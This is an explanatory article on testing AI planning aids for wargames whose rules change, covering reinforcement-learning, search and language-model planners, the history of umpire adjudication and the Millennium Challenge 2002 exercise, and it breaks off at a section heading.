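# Testing AI planning aids for conflicts whose rules change during use

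## What is an AI planning aid, and how can the rules of a conflict change under it?

An AI planning aid is software that proposes, compares or revises military plans for a human who makes the decisions. Developers train and test much of this software in computer simulations of combat, where the rules usually stay the same. In war, the rules can change when either side introduces a new weapon, a government forbids a kind of attack, or an enemy stops behaving as expected. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) argues that AI success in competitive games is hard to carry over to real operations partly because those games have fixed rules and defined parameters.

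### Terms from wargaming

A wargame is a model of conflict in which people's decisions shape events and no real forces fight. NATO's definition covers only the simulation of a military operation with specific rules, data, methods and procedures. Because that definition leaves out the players' decisions, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) departs from it. Rubel (2006) argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that a computer program is not in itself a wargame, because a wargame needs human players, though the players may use programs to help them. AI researchers use the word more loosely and often apply it to a simulator in which software plays both sides.

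In a 1905 example of the older practice, British Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months running a war game about a conflict between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days.

The mechanics of a game are the rules that fix what actions are possible and what results they have, such as how many ships a port can load in a day or how often a gun hits. The word applies to both a simulation and the world it represents, so the range of a real missile is part of the mechanics of a real war. The umpire, called the "adjudicator" in most handbooks, is the person or team that decides the results of moves, as Grierson and his staff did in 1905. Umpires use fixed rules, judgement or both. Blue is one's own side and Red is the opposing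 side.

A course of action is one of the candidate plans a commander compares for reaching a military goal. Headquarters at every level play these plans through against an imagined enemy before choosing one, and the Ministry of Defence considers this probably the most common form of wargaming in British defence. An AI planning aid fits most naturally into this stage of a staff's work.

### Three kinds of planner

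One way to build a planner is to train it by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) defines this as a process in which software takes an action in an environment, receives a reward or a punishment and enters a new state. Over many repetitions, it develops a policy, which gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that works this way. A simulated squad of about ten soldiers learned to attack an enemy squad in a digital copy of a training village at Fort Irwin, California. The squad earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and lost 5 for being destroyed, while each individual death on either side counted for about half a point. Training took 3.8 hours on one desktop computer, with the simulator running at 50 times normal speed. The rewards settled at a steady level,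 but the squad never destroyed the enemy squad.

A learned policy can also choose a whole plan at once. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained policies to plan an air strike by choosing the routes, the timing of the attack on the air defences, the weapons, the decoys, and how many defending sites may survive before the strike aircraft turn back. These choices combine into 8,640 courses of action, including standing down, and each policy learned from 8,000 simulated missions.

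Reinforcement learning can adapt to changing conditions, as *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* says, but only while the learning continues. Most systems stop learning before anyone uses them. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a review for the UK Ministry of Defence, points out that such systems acquire no new knowledge in use and have to go offline for retraining.

A search planner does most of its computation when it has to choose a move. It needs a forward model, which predicts what will follow from an action. The planner uses this model to simulate many sequences of moves, scores the resulting positions and picks a move that leads to a good one. In *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (2026), which concerns one spacecraft chasing another, the search considers nine possible thruster impulses at each step, simulates ahead and executes the impulse it has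 tried most often.

An engineer may write the forward model's rules by hand, or the model may be trained. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has paid for a tool that uses a trained forward model to suggest moves in the commercial wargame *Flashpoint Campaigns*. One trained model predicts where units will be and what casualties they will take, and another scores each side's chance of victory. The tool then generates moves at random and shows the player those with the best scores. In its 2022 *Serapis Tasking Form* for the next stage of that work, Dstl asked its contractor to examine how easily the trained system could deal with situations outside its training set.

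A language-model planner reads a description of the situation and writes a plan. An early system, *COA-GPT* (2024), produced its first courses of action within seconds and revised them when a commander gave feedback. In *IFPV* (2026), several language-model agents turn a commander's intent into a sequence of actions, which is then tested in a simulation with an active opponent because evaluation by text alone is less reliable. A language model's assumptions about what weapons do come from its training text and from whatever the staff gives it, and it has no table of probabilities that a staff officer could read. Any simulation used to check the plan has its own mechanics, which can also go out of date.

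### What can change

Corbett writes the planning problem in the form that reinforcement learning normally uses, a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), meaning the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The form has no separate place for an enemy, so Red's behaviour disappears into P. To bring it out again, let *b* stand for Red's action, let σ(b | s) be the probability that Red takes it, and let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the chance of each result once both sides have moved. Then

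P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

Blue experiences an average over everything Red might do. In a conflict written this way, five elements can change: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities T, the objectives that the reward stands for, and the opponent's policy σ.

The state is the information about the situation that the planner can represent. For Bagci and colleagues, it is a list of 304 numbers with a fixed layout that has room for ten aircraft, eight defensive systems, six targets and two circles of closed airspace. If Red sets up a ninth missile site, the list has no room for it.

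The available actions change when someone permits or forbids one. Rules of engagement, the orders that limit how forces may fight, can close a stretch of airspace overnight, which removes some of the twelve corridors open to a strike in the same system. Before take-off, the software can identify the planned strike routes that cross the closed area and assign them a probability of zero. New equipment can also add actions, as when a squad acquires mortar support.

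Sometimes the pieces and the orders stay the same and only the results differ. Suppose Red fits its air-defence missiles with a better seeker. The same aircraft fly the same corridor, but fewer come back. This is a change in T, and it does not appear on the map.

Goodman and colleagues illustrate a change of objective with a player who is trying to capture a strategic location and then receives orders to fall back and reinforce elsewhere. After the orders, capturing the location no longer justifies casualties. A smaller change, in how much each goal matters, also counts. Bagci and colleagues gave the destruction of targets a weight of 0.40 in their reward and the survival of crewed aircraft 0.35, and they fixed those weights before training. If a commander later cares more about the crews than about the target, the policy will have been trained for a different objective.

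The kamikaze attacks of the Pacific war are a well-known example of a change in an opponent's policy. Admiral Nimitz said in 1950 that the US Navy's wargames had prepared it for everything Japan did except these attacks. Aircraft and ships obeyed the same physics as before, but Japanese pilots used them in a way that no player had tried. A search planner can also leave out actions that an opponent might take. In *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games*, the pursuer's search gives equal probability to its quarry coasting or fleeing and has no branch for any other action.

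A rule change differs from ordinary bad luck. Rubel, following the analyst John Hanley, separates uncertainty like that of a dice roll, where the process is known and only the result varies, from cases in which people understand the problem too poorly to write the process down. A stated loss rate of one in ten already allows for a convoy that does not arrive. A rule change alters the rate itself or adds something the rate never covered.

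### Announced changes, unannounced changes and corrections

A change is announced if the people who run the planner learn of it by the time it takes effect. New orders and rules of engagement come from one's own side and are usually announced, while Red's new weapons and tactics usually are not. Notice gives developers a chance to adapt the software. When the code and settings of the video game *Dota 2* changed while OpenAI was training software to play it, the company devised a method it called "surgery" to continue training instead of starting again, which would have been very expensive. Even when a change is announced, someone has to enter it into the planner, and the planner needs a place for it. A third circle of closed airspace is as hard to fit into the 304-number list as a ninth missile site, even if headquarters announces it.

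A change in the rules may reflect a change in the world or only a change in someone's model of it. Between the world wars, the US Navy tested the accuracy of air attacks in live exercises and used the results to improve the wargame rules at its Naval War College. The old rules had been inaccurate, even though bombing itself had not changed. In the Second World War, a Royal Navy unit used wargames to study night attacks on convoys and concluded, correctly, that U-boats were slipping in among the merchant ships rather than firing from outside the convoy. This corrected a British misunderstanding of a method the U-boats were already using. Rubel gives a simpler example, an umpire who looks up a result in the wrong weapons table, and warns against excusing such errors as the fog of war.

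Any planner trained in a simplified simulator is subject to corrections of this kind. Corbett reports that the simulator behind AGAMOTTO has no drones, no scouts sent ahead to check a road, and no way for soldiers to take cover in buildings. If a later version added cover, the mechanics would be new to the trained policy, even though real soldiers have always taken cover in buildings.

A correction to the simulator and a change in the world both leave the planner with rules that differ from those it was built on, but they require different repairs. When the world changes, old combat records become misleading, and staff need to give the simulator new figures from that date onward. The records remain valid after a correction, but staff need to recheck every plan that relied on the faulty simulator, including plans that nobody had reason to doubt.

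Defence researchers were working on this problem by the winter of 2021–22, when Dstl commissioned a review of AI techniques for wargames with hidden opponents. Dstl's *Serapis Tasking Form* for the review states that related work on how AIs might play wargames "with rules that change during play" was "already underway", and excludes the subject from the contract for that reason. The form gives no results from that work.

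### The convoy example

An invented example illustrates these distinctions. Blue must supply a garrison by one of two routes. A convoy is lost with probability 0.10 on the north route and 0.30 on the south route. There are three states (a convoy is waiting, has arrived or is lost) and two actions (send it north or send it south), and the objective is to get as many convoys through as possible. The planner therefore sends every convoy north. Out of 100 convoys, this plan would lose 10 on average, while splitting them evenly between the routes would lose 20.

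Then Red brings in a new drone, and the chance of losing a convoy on the northern route rises to 0.50. The southern route stays at 0.30 and is now the better choice. A planner that keeps sending convoys north will lose, on average, 50 in 100 instead of 30. If the drone had raised the northern figure only to 0.25, the mechanics would still have changed, but north would have remained the better route.

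How the planner takes account of the change depends on where it stores the old 0.10. A search planner stores the number in its forward model, so it will keep computing a 0.90 chance of arrival until an analyst who learns of the drone changes the number to 0.50. The next run will then choose south. A learned policy may have no such number to edit, only a strong preference for north learned from the old value, and the usual remedy is more training. A language model's response depends heavily on whether the drone appears in the reports it reads and how much weight it gives them.

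Red could produce the same 0.50 loss rate in different ways. It might fly the drone every day and bring each convoy's chance of loss to one half. Or it might fly the drone on a random half of the days, with nine convoys in ten lost on those days and one in ten on the others. The long-run loss rate would still be 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.50, but a Blue staff that could tell the days apart would wait for a day without the drone and lose only one convoy in ten.

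Past records help to distinguish a change in the world from a correction to an earlier estimate. Suppose 20 convoys had gone north before the trouble began and 2 had been lost. If the true chance of losing a convoy had been 0.50 all along, the chance of losing 2 or fewer out of 20 would have been about 1 in 5,000, so something in the world has almost certainly changed. If the 0.10 had come from a simulator and no convoy had yet sailed, Blue could not tell whether a new drone had raised the risk or the simulator's estimate had been wrong from the start.

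The planner's consistency has another drawback. While every convoy goes north, Blue learns nothing new about the south, so its figure of 0.30 for that route dates from the last convoy that took it. Replacing that kind of knowledge takes many trials. Bagci and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 59 trials without a violation to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a plan breaks a limit in no more than 5 per cent of its runs. They also note that a learner that always stands down keeps a perfect safety record but finds out nothing about the alternatives.

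## How do wargame umpires decide outcomes, and when do they change the rules?

A wargame umpire has to tell the players whether a convoy got past Red's new drone, even if no convoy has met the drone before and there are no losses to count. Since the nineteenth century, officers have argued about how much of that decision to leave to written rules and how much to the umpire's judgement.

### From tables to judgement

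Georg von Reisswitz, a junior Prussian officer, showed his Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame") to the king and his generals in 1824. Earlier German wargames were close to chess, with pieces that moved from square to square and were removed outright by a successful attack. Reisswitz used an accurate map and gave each unit a strength that enemy fire gradually reduced. The players wrote orders, and an umpire moved the blocks on the map the way he thought real troops would have carried out those orders. Each turn represented two minutes, in which a cavalry squadron could cover 400 paces of open ground, 250 of light forest or 100 uphill. When the rules didn't cover a situation, the umpire used his experience to decide what happened.

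Writers disagree about the role of chance. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, describes the original casualty tables as deterministic, meaning that the same fire at the same range always caused the same loss. In the 1824 manual, however, the umpire throws dice to decide the damage. In Turnitsa's example, a naval gun fires 100 rounds, each with a 0.25 chance of hitting. A deterministic umpire awards 25 hits every time. With dice, the average is still 25, but about one result in twenty falls below 17 or above 33. The difference is greater when a plan depends on a single event, such as a convoy reaching a garrison. Always losing one truck in ten is an inconvenience, but a one-in-ten chance of losing the whole convoy may leave the garrison without food.

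Later editions reflected changes in warfare. Wilhelm von Tschischwitz's 1862 manual added railways, the telegraph and breech-loading guns, and also simplified the rules. Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870 then made the game popular, and the army ran short of officers who knew the rules well enough to umpire. Wilhelm Jacob Meckel, a lieutenant who published treatises on the game in 1873 and 1875, complained that the rules prevented umpires from using their expertise and were too rigid for the variety of real battles. He also complained that the casualty calculations slowed the game while making little difference to players' decisions, and that few officers would take the trouble to learn the rules. He kept the dice and the loss tables but wanted the umpire to have more freedom with the rest.

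General Julius von Verdy du Vernois went further in 1876 and proposed dropping the rules, tables and dice. His umpire decided everything, and the game centered on hidden information and delayed messages. This "free" Kriegsspiel largely replaced the "rigid" kind among professional officers. Much of its success came from being easier to learn, so that success is weak evidence that free umpires were more accurate.

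### One move under four methods

The convoy example, in which all figures are invented, shows how the methods differ. Blue sends a convoy along the north route, where the rulebook gives a 0.10 chance of loss. Red attacks it with the new drone, which the rulebook does not cover. The umpire rolls dice that give a number from 1 to 100 and gets 38.

Under rigid adjudication, the umpire must accept the result given by the game system, which may be a printed table or a computer program. The umpire finds the entry for the north route, which makes the convoy fail on a throw of 1 to 10. The throw was 38, so the convoy arrives and the drone has had no effect. A computer works in the same way with longer tables. OPAnalytics' *Adjudication*, background material for a 2020 wargaming course in Australia, gives an example in which a shot has a 12 per cent chance of destroying a vehicle, a 9 per cent chance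 of immobilising it and a 14 per cent chance of disabling its weapons. The computer draws 0.18321, which lies between 0.12 and 0.21, so the vehicle can no longer move.

Under semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the rules and adjusts them. The closest entry to the drone attack is an attack by a light aircraft. The umpire takes that entry's loss rate and raises it slightly, to 0.40, because the convoy has no weapon that can reach the drone. Any throw from 1 to 40 now destroys the convoy, including the same throw of 38.

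A free umpire ignores the dice. This one once commanded a transport company and reasons that the drone's crew would wait for the convoy to reach a bridge, where the trucks bunch together. The umpire rules that a third of the trucks burn and the rest turn back, reaching the garrison two days late by another road. Turnitsa considers results of this kind much more meaningful to players than a report of losses, and here Blue has learned that its convoys are vulnerable at bridges. But a different umpire could have let the convoy through, and nobody can tell afterwards how likely this one thought the outcome was.

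A panel of umpires can express its judgement as a probability. For example, five umpires each write down the chance that a convoy will be lost, without discussing it, and reveal their estimates together. The estimates are 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.90, and the panel uses the median, 0.35. On a roll from 1 to 100, the convoy is lost at 35 or below, so it survives a roll of 38.

A panel that puts the north route's loss rate at 0.35 is implying that Blue should go south, where the rate is 0.30. But a Blue player who hears only that the convoy got through will probably send the next one north as well.

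Writing the odds in private keeps junior umpires from following whoever speaks first. Rank does influence rulings, and Mouat (2025) lists "Senior Officer Present" as an adjudication method alongside judgement panels and voting. The median limits the influence of any one card. If the umpire who wrote 0.90 had written 1.00, the median would have stayed at 0.35, while the mean would have risen from 0.42 to 0.44. If the same umpire had written zero, the median would have dropped to 0.25 and the mean to 0.24, so the protection is only partial in a panel of five. The median offers no protection against a mistake that most of the panel share, which is a serious possibility if all five learned about drones from the same briefing. The spread of the cards is also worth keeping, because estimates running from 0.20 to 0.90 show that the panel does not know what the drone can do, and the median alone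 would hide this.

### Open and closed adjudication

Umpires also choose how much of their reasoning the players hear. In closed adjudication, they confer out of the players' hearing and announce a result, while in open adjudication the participants discuss the outcome together. Turnitsa gives the matrix game, invented by Chris Engle, as an example of open adjudication. A player argues that an action should succeed, opponents argue that it should not, and the referee turns the arguments into a probability and throws dice. OPAnalytics describes ways to keep the discussion short, such as limiting each player to their three best reasons.

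Open discussion brings in knowledge that the umpires lack. In the convoy game, a Blue driver might point out that the northern bridge has a covered approach. But discussion takes time, favours good talkers, and can give away secrets. To explain why the drone attack should work, Red would have to tell Blue where the drone is based.

A less obvious drawback of closed rulings is that players may not learn why they lost forces. In an essay reprinted in *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), Rubel describes umpires who tell Blue what percentage of its force it has lost and where its units now are, but not why. Blue's commander has to guess what went wrong before making the next move. Rubel argues that a real commander would have had much of the missing information, and that players lack it only because time or preparation was short. He therefore rejects the defence, which umpires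 sometimes give, that leaving it out simulates the fog of war. A closed umpire can avoid the problem by telling each side the reasons its own troops could have observed. For example, Blue's drivers would know that they had been attacked from the air at the bridge, even if they did not know where the aircraft had taken off.

### The umpire as a player

Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the usual adjudication methods produce unreliable results on novel problems with little experience or data to draw on, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict. The paper adds that these methods also fail when the purpose is to explore a situation rather than to teach officers about one that is already well understood. Downes-Martin, a research professor at the US Naval War College, gives two main causes. Game designers wrongly assume that umpires are impartial controllers,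 when they are really the dominant players. Designers also treat the players' decisions as the main product of the game.

The free ruling on the convoy shows how an umpire comes to dominate a game. Blue chose a road and Red chose to attack, but the umpire chose the bridge, the number of burned trucks, the retreat and the two-day delay, and both sides had to plan their next moves around those choices. An umpire has much less room in a gunnery duel, because trials have measured how often the guns hit and a colleague could check the ruling against the figures. No such figures exist for a nuclear exchange between regional powers. Mouat puts politics, morale, influence and cyber operations in a similar class, because human nature or a lack of data matters more there than measurement. An umpire ruling on these subjects has to supply a theory of how they work, and the players respond to that theory.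 An analyst who later studies only the players' decisions will mistake some of the umpire's beliefs for findings about the conflict.

Written rules also depend on judgement. Many games give a whole brigade one number for its strength in attack and another for defence. OPAnalytics observes that such numbers move some of the umpire's judgement to the game's designer, who had to weigh training, morale and leadership to set them. Nobody at the table can question the designer's judgement, because the designer is absent. The rigid ruling on the convoy decided the move as if drones had no effect, although nobody believed that.

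The best argument for free judgement is that rules can deal only with what their author foresaw, and a rule change is by definition something the author did not foresee or got wrong. An umpire who has heard of a new drone can at least take it into account. But Turnitsa calls free adjudication labour-intensive and open to the referees' opinions. Meckel, by contrast, complained that rules slowed the game down. Both can be right, since Meckel's umpires calculated casualties by hand and a modern program does it in moments. The sensible course is for the umpire to use judgement the first time something new appears, then write the ruling down as a rule for every later occasion. Otherwise the umpire may decide the same attack differently another day, and the players will be unable to tell whether the conflict has changed or only the umpire's judgement.

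*Wargame Pathologies*, by researchers at CNA (the non-profit that runs the US Navy's federally funded research centre) and staff of the Naval War College, catalogues the reasons military games fail to meet their objectives. One is undocumented "hand waving" by the people running the game. Rubel's essay explains that umpires hand wave when they allow something that breaks the rules or the laws of physics, usually because they are working at too general a level to notice. They might let a Marine brigade join up with its stored equipment at sea, although nobody has shown that this can be done. Rubel accepts that a hand wave is sometimes justified, for instance in a game about equipment that does not exist yet. The remedy is for the game's director to insist that umpires record the major assumptions behind each ruling. Analysts can then trace a result back to its assumptions and refuse to draw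 a conclusion from it if the assumptions are poor.

Weuve and colleagues apply the same demand to the models that umpires consult. Controllers who do not understand a model's limits tend to trust its output too much. They may also use a model for a purpose it was not designed for, such as using a rough model of air combat, built for a game about supplies, in a game about air combat.

Rotating the umpires also helps prevent one person's theory from shaping a whole series of games. It works best between games, because an umpire who takes over mid-game may unknowingly reverse earlier rulings unless the previous umpire wrote down the reasons for them. If two umpires rule differently on the same recorded move, the organisers also learn how much the result depended on who was umpiring.

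### Filling a gap, correcting a rule and overruling a result

Umpires depart from the written rules for different reasons, though the departures can look alike to players. *Wargame Pathologies* groups rules that are "wrong or incomplete" under one heading, but a wrong rule and an incomplete rule require different treatment. Both also differ from a sound rule whose outcome somebody dislikes.

An umpire fills a gap when no rule covers a move, as the panel did when it gave the drone a figure of 0.35. No existing rule was wrong, and no earlier result needs to be reviewed. The new figure is a guess, even if a careful one, and it should apply to the next drone attack whichever side launches it.

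An umpire corrects a rule when evidence from outside the game shows that it is wrong. Between the wars, for example, the US Naval War College revised its air-attack rules based on the Navy's live exercises. The college's rules were extensive, and the 1936 edition of the tactical rules contained gunnery tables, torpedo fire cards, and provisions for visibility, smoke, speed and fuel. Mistakes in them mattered because the games were so close to real planning. Each year's course ended with a month-long "Big Game", which, according to the Hoover Institution, usually simulated all or part of the plan for a possible war with Japan. Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that gaming at the college made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the Navy's change from a fleet built around battleships to one built around carriers. If so, the air-attack figures helped form the views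 of officers who would later command those carriers.

The same kind of correction is harder to make in software, where nobody sees the table. Rubel recalls a large game for students from several war colleges that used a computer simulation, the Rand Strategic Assessment System, to decide the results of moves. The officers commanding Blue's aircraft kept complaining about their results. The staff investigated and found that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. Somebody had apparently entered that figure some years before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles arrived, and it had stayed the same while other parts of the program were regularly updated. Rubel attributes this to programmers reusing old code, and he worries about the decisions that earlier runs may have influenced.

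That discovery began with complaints from players who disliked losing. A complaint therefore doesn't prove bad faith, and an umpire who dismisses every complaint will keep some bad rules. The change was a correction because the investigation found a reason for it that held no matter which side benefited. An umpire can check a change by asking whether they would have made it if the old rule had been helping the side that complained.

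An umpire who overrules a result changes that result but not the rule behind it. The most famous example comes from the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway, held aboard the battleship *Yamato* on 1–4 May 1942. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, chief of staff to the fleet's commander, Admiral Yamamoto, presided. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) gives the usual account. The officer playing the Americans sent land-based bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and awarded nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which kept the *Akagi* afloat. The *Kaga* still sank, but it returned in a later game about the next operation, against New Caledonia and Fiji. In the actual battle a month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships and two other carriers.

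Historians have often treated this as a case of arrogance. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, in their history of the battle, call the whole game "four days of scripted silliness". The museum's curator, Rob Doane, is more cautious because the story rests on a single witness and any records of the game are gone. That witness, Fuchida Mitsuo, commanded the *Akagi*'s air group and published his account in 1951. Scholars have caught him in other errors, including a false claim to have attended the Japanese surrender, and he had an interest in blaming the high command.

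Doane's other reason is that Ugaki may have been right about the bombers. In the real battle, B-17s from Midway attacked the carriers from high altitude, much as in the game, but the carriers were destroyed by dive-bombers. Cox (2017), in *H-006-1*, a history of the battle for the US Navy, counts more than 320 bombs dropped by B-17s without a hit on a Japanese ship.

Cox also gives another version of the story, in which the officer playing the Americans did just what Admiral Nimitz later did, the umpire ruled those actions "impossible", and the Japanese recovered their lost ships. The two versions describe different faults, since reducing nine hits to three is a decision about bombing accuracy, while calling a move impossible is a decision about what the enemy would dare to do. The performance of the B-17s can't justify the second decision.

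Even in the account that favours Ugaki, the ruling did not correct the rules. An umpire who believed that high-level bombers could rarely hit a moving ship should have changed the table for all such attacks and thrown again. No record shows how dice throws were converted into hits. If the number of hits was the total of two ordinary dice, the chance of nine or more was 10 in 36, and the fault would have been in the table rather than in an unlucky throw. Cutting one result to three hits would have left that table in place for the next attack. The inaccuracy of bombers also does not explain the return of the *Kaga*. Even with a corrected table, the Japanese would still have needed to work out what dive-bombers might do to the same carriers.

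Overruling can distort a comparison of plans even when each decision seems harmless. Suppose, in the convoy example, that the true chance of loss in the north is 0.50 and that the staff favors the northern plan. Whenever a northern convoy fails, the umpire calls it bad luck and allows one more throw. A convoy is now lost only if both throws fail, which has a chance of 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. In 100 games, the north loses about 25 convoys instead of 50, while the south, which gets no second throws, still loses about 30. The north now appears safer than the south, although its true chance of loss is higher and no written rule has changed.

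Directors can have legitimate reasons to overrule a result. Players' time is expensive, and most military games have to end on a fixed day. If a lucky throw on the first morning sinks the fleet that everyone has come to practise with, the director may put it back, as the controllers of the US exercise Millennium Challenge did in 2002. This is fine for training, but it becomes misleading if the final report presents the fleet's later success as a finding. Pressure to do so can come from above. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin warns directors that they must manage their own bosses, senior players and sponsors from the game's design through to the report.

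OPAnalytics considers another response to a disputed ruling, which is to replay the game from the same point with a different result. This would show whether the ruling mattered, but it is difficult in practice. Many computer systems cannot reset their clocks, and there may not be time for a second run. Players also remember what happened. Someone whose boldness ended badly will probably be more careful the second time, so a difference between the two runs may come from the player and not the ruling.

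### What a rule-change log should record

OPAnalytics argues that adjudication must serve later analysis as well as the players, and that a replay of the game alone is rarely enough for that analysis. Analysts also need to know what the players were thinking and to have records that let them trace a strange result to its source. A short entry made at the time is enough to record a rule change. The example below, for the panel's ruling on the drone, is invented.

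| What to record | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Time of the decision | Turn 4, before the dice |
| Kind of change | Gap filled; the rulebook has no entry for drones |
| Old and new rule | North route: loss rate 0.10, or 0.35 when a drone attacks |
| Reasons and evidence | No trial data; panel assumed the convoy cannot shoot the drone down |
| Who decided | Five named umpires; cards of 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.90 |
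| Dice and result | 38; convoy arrived |
| Scope | Every drone attack on a convoy, by either side, from turn 4 |
| Earlier results affected | None; no drone flew before turn 4 |
| Who knows | Red knows the figure; Blue knows only that drones are attacking |
| Software to update | Planning aid still uses 0.10 for the north |
| Review | When the first report on the real drone arrives |

The time of the decision matters because an umpire who changes the odds after seeing the dice is choosing the result. For an overruling, the entry should keep both the original result and its replacement, so that an analyst can restore the original. For a correction, the line on earlier results will usually be the longest, since it has to list every move that used the faulty rule. The entry includes a line on software because the AI planner has its own copy of the old figure.

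The kind of change also determines what people can learn from the game's records. Suppose developers simulate 10,000 convoys against the drone, using the panel's figure of 0.35, and train a planner on the results. About 3,500 convoys will fail, and a statistician could estimate the loss rate to within about one percentage point. But that estimate would only recover the number on the middle card. The 10,000 games contain no more information about the real drone than the five umpires had when they wrote their cards, and without the log, the planner's developers would have no way to know this.

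## How do wargames handle an opponent who does something nobody planned for?

An umpire can rule on a drone attack only if somebody playing Red thinks of making one. The surprises a wargame can produce therefore depend on who chooses Red's moves and how much freedom they have.

### What a Red team does

A Red team plays the opponent. Its members study how an enemy might fight, choose Red's moves and try to defeat Blue's plan.

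A scripted opponent follows a plan the organisers wrote before the game, whatever Blue does. This suits basic training, because every class meets the same problem and instructors can compare the results. It is also convenient for testing software. In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues describe a British project that trained software to command Red. In one of its two scenarios, Blue follows the same course of action in every game, sending two tank groups and a frigate to seize a stretch of coast.

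A free opponent receives forces, a goal and some limits, and chooses its own methods. A plan can look better against a scripted opponent than against a free one. In the invented convoy example, suppose the new drone can cover only one route at a time and raises the chance of losing a convoy there to 0.50. Without the drone, the chance is 0.10 in the north and 0.30 in the south. A scripted Red always flies the drone over the north, so Blue sends everything south and loses 30 convoys in 100. A free Red notices and moves the drone south, where Blue now loses 50 in 100.

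Blue's safest plan is to send one convoy in three north, chosen at random. If the drone is in the north, the expected loss is ⅓ × 0.50 + ⅔ × 0.30, or about 0.37. If it is in the south, the loss is ⅓ × 0.10 + ⅔ × 0.50, which is also about 0.37. No other mixture guarantees Blue a lower expected loss. If Blue had tested only against the script, it would have chosen a plan that showed 30 losses in the test but could lose 50 against an enemy who adapted.

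### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over Red's freedom concerns Millennium Challenge, which US Joint Forces Command ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002 on the orders of Congress. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the exercise was meant to assess whether a joint task force could carry out "rapid decisive operations", a new concept for winning wars quickly. More than 13,500 people took part, some as troops exercising at American bases and others in a network of 42 linked simulation models. It cost $250 million, according to Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*.

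The scenario was set in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, playing a rogue general who controlled the south of a country on the Gulf. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had told reporters that the exercise was "free play" and that Red could win.

Red's freedom was limited from the start, as Van Riper (2002) describes in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a secret report that the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. Red could not start significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because Blue lacked the staff to operate around the clock. Red also could not interfere with Blue's ships and troops as they moved into the Gulf before play began. Blue, meanwhile, could use weapons that did not yet exist. It fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than the US Navy would have owned even if the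 first batch of 50 had arrived a year early.

Van Riper expected Blue to intercept his radio and telephone traffic, so he avoided both where he could. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers used flashing lights to direct aircraft preparing to take off. His subordinates had general orders and enough shared understanding to act without asking him, which he called being "in command and out of control". On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and saw no reaction from Blue.

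Blue had sent Red a list of demands with a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper took the deadline as the time Blue would attack, and struck first with missiles from ships, aircraft and the shore. Jones reports that the missiles destroyed and sank 19 American ships, including the aircraft carrier, within ten minutes. Some of these ships probably weren't sunk, since Van Riper himself listed some separately as "out of action".

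The attack was less of a surprise than the story usually suggests. In a summary dated 15 July, Blue's intelligence analysts had judged that Red was training to strike an important American vessel with missiles from ships and aircraft, timed to arrive almost together. Blue's commanders still left the fleet exposed to this kind of attack.

An umpire told Van Riper that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. The control group ruled that only four ships had been destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and the rest of the fleet continued the game. According to Van Riper, the controllers worked backwards from the schedule and left Blue with the fewest ships it needed to continue the exercise.

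The night rules changed on 28 July and again on 29 July, when the new version read that on land "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may." That same day, the exercise director began bypassing Van Riper and sending orders to Red's chief of staff. According to one message, Red's air defences would switch on their radars before a Blue landing so that Blue could find and bomb them. If that failed, the controllers would turn them off.

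Van Riper asked on 29 July to use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland. The director refused, saying it did not fit the character of the general Van Riper was playing. Van Riper's stand-in asked again on 1 August and was refused because Blue's response would require a higher security classification than the exercise had. On 5 August, Blue's planners found they had too few troops to take four defended islands, so the controllers had Red's forces surrender two of them. Blue also could not find Van Riper's character in the simulation. The controllers scripted his position each day until a raid killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

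The controllers refused some moves for reasons unrelated to tactics. Red wanted terrorists to shoot down an airliner carrying Blue's troops. The controllers said no because the computer running Blue's deployment schedule was short of memory, and nobody could stop or change the run.

Van Riper concluded that the outcome had been "preordained" since at least 31 July and that Blue had not faced an enemy who could win. He gave up command of Red and stayed on as an adviser.

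### The organisers' case

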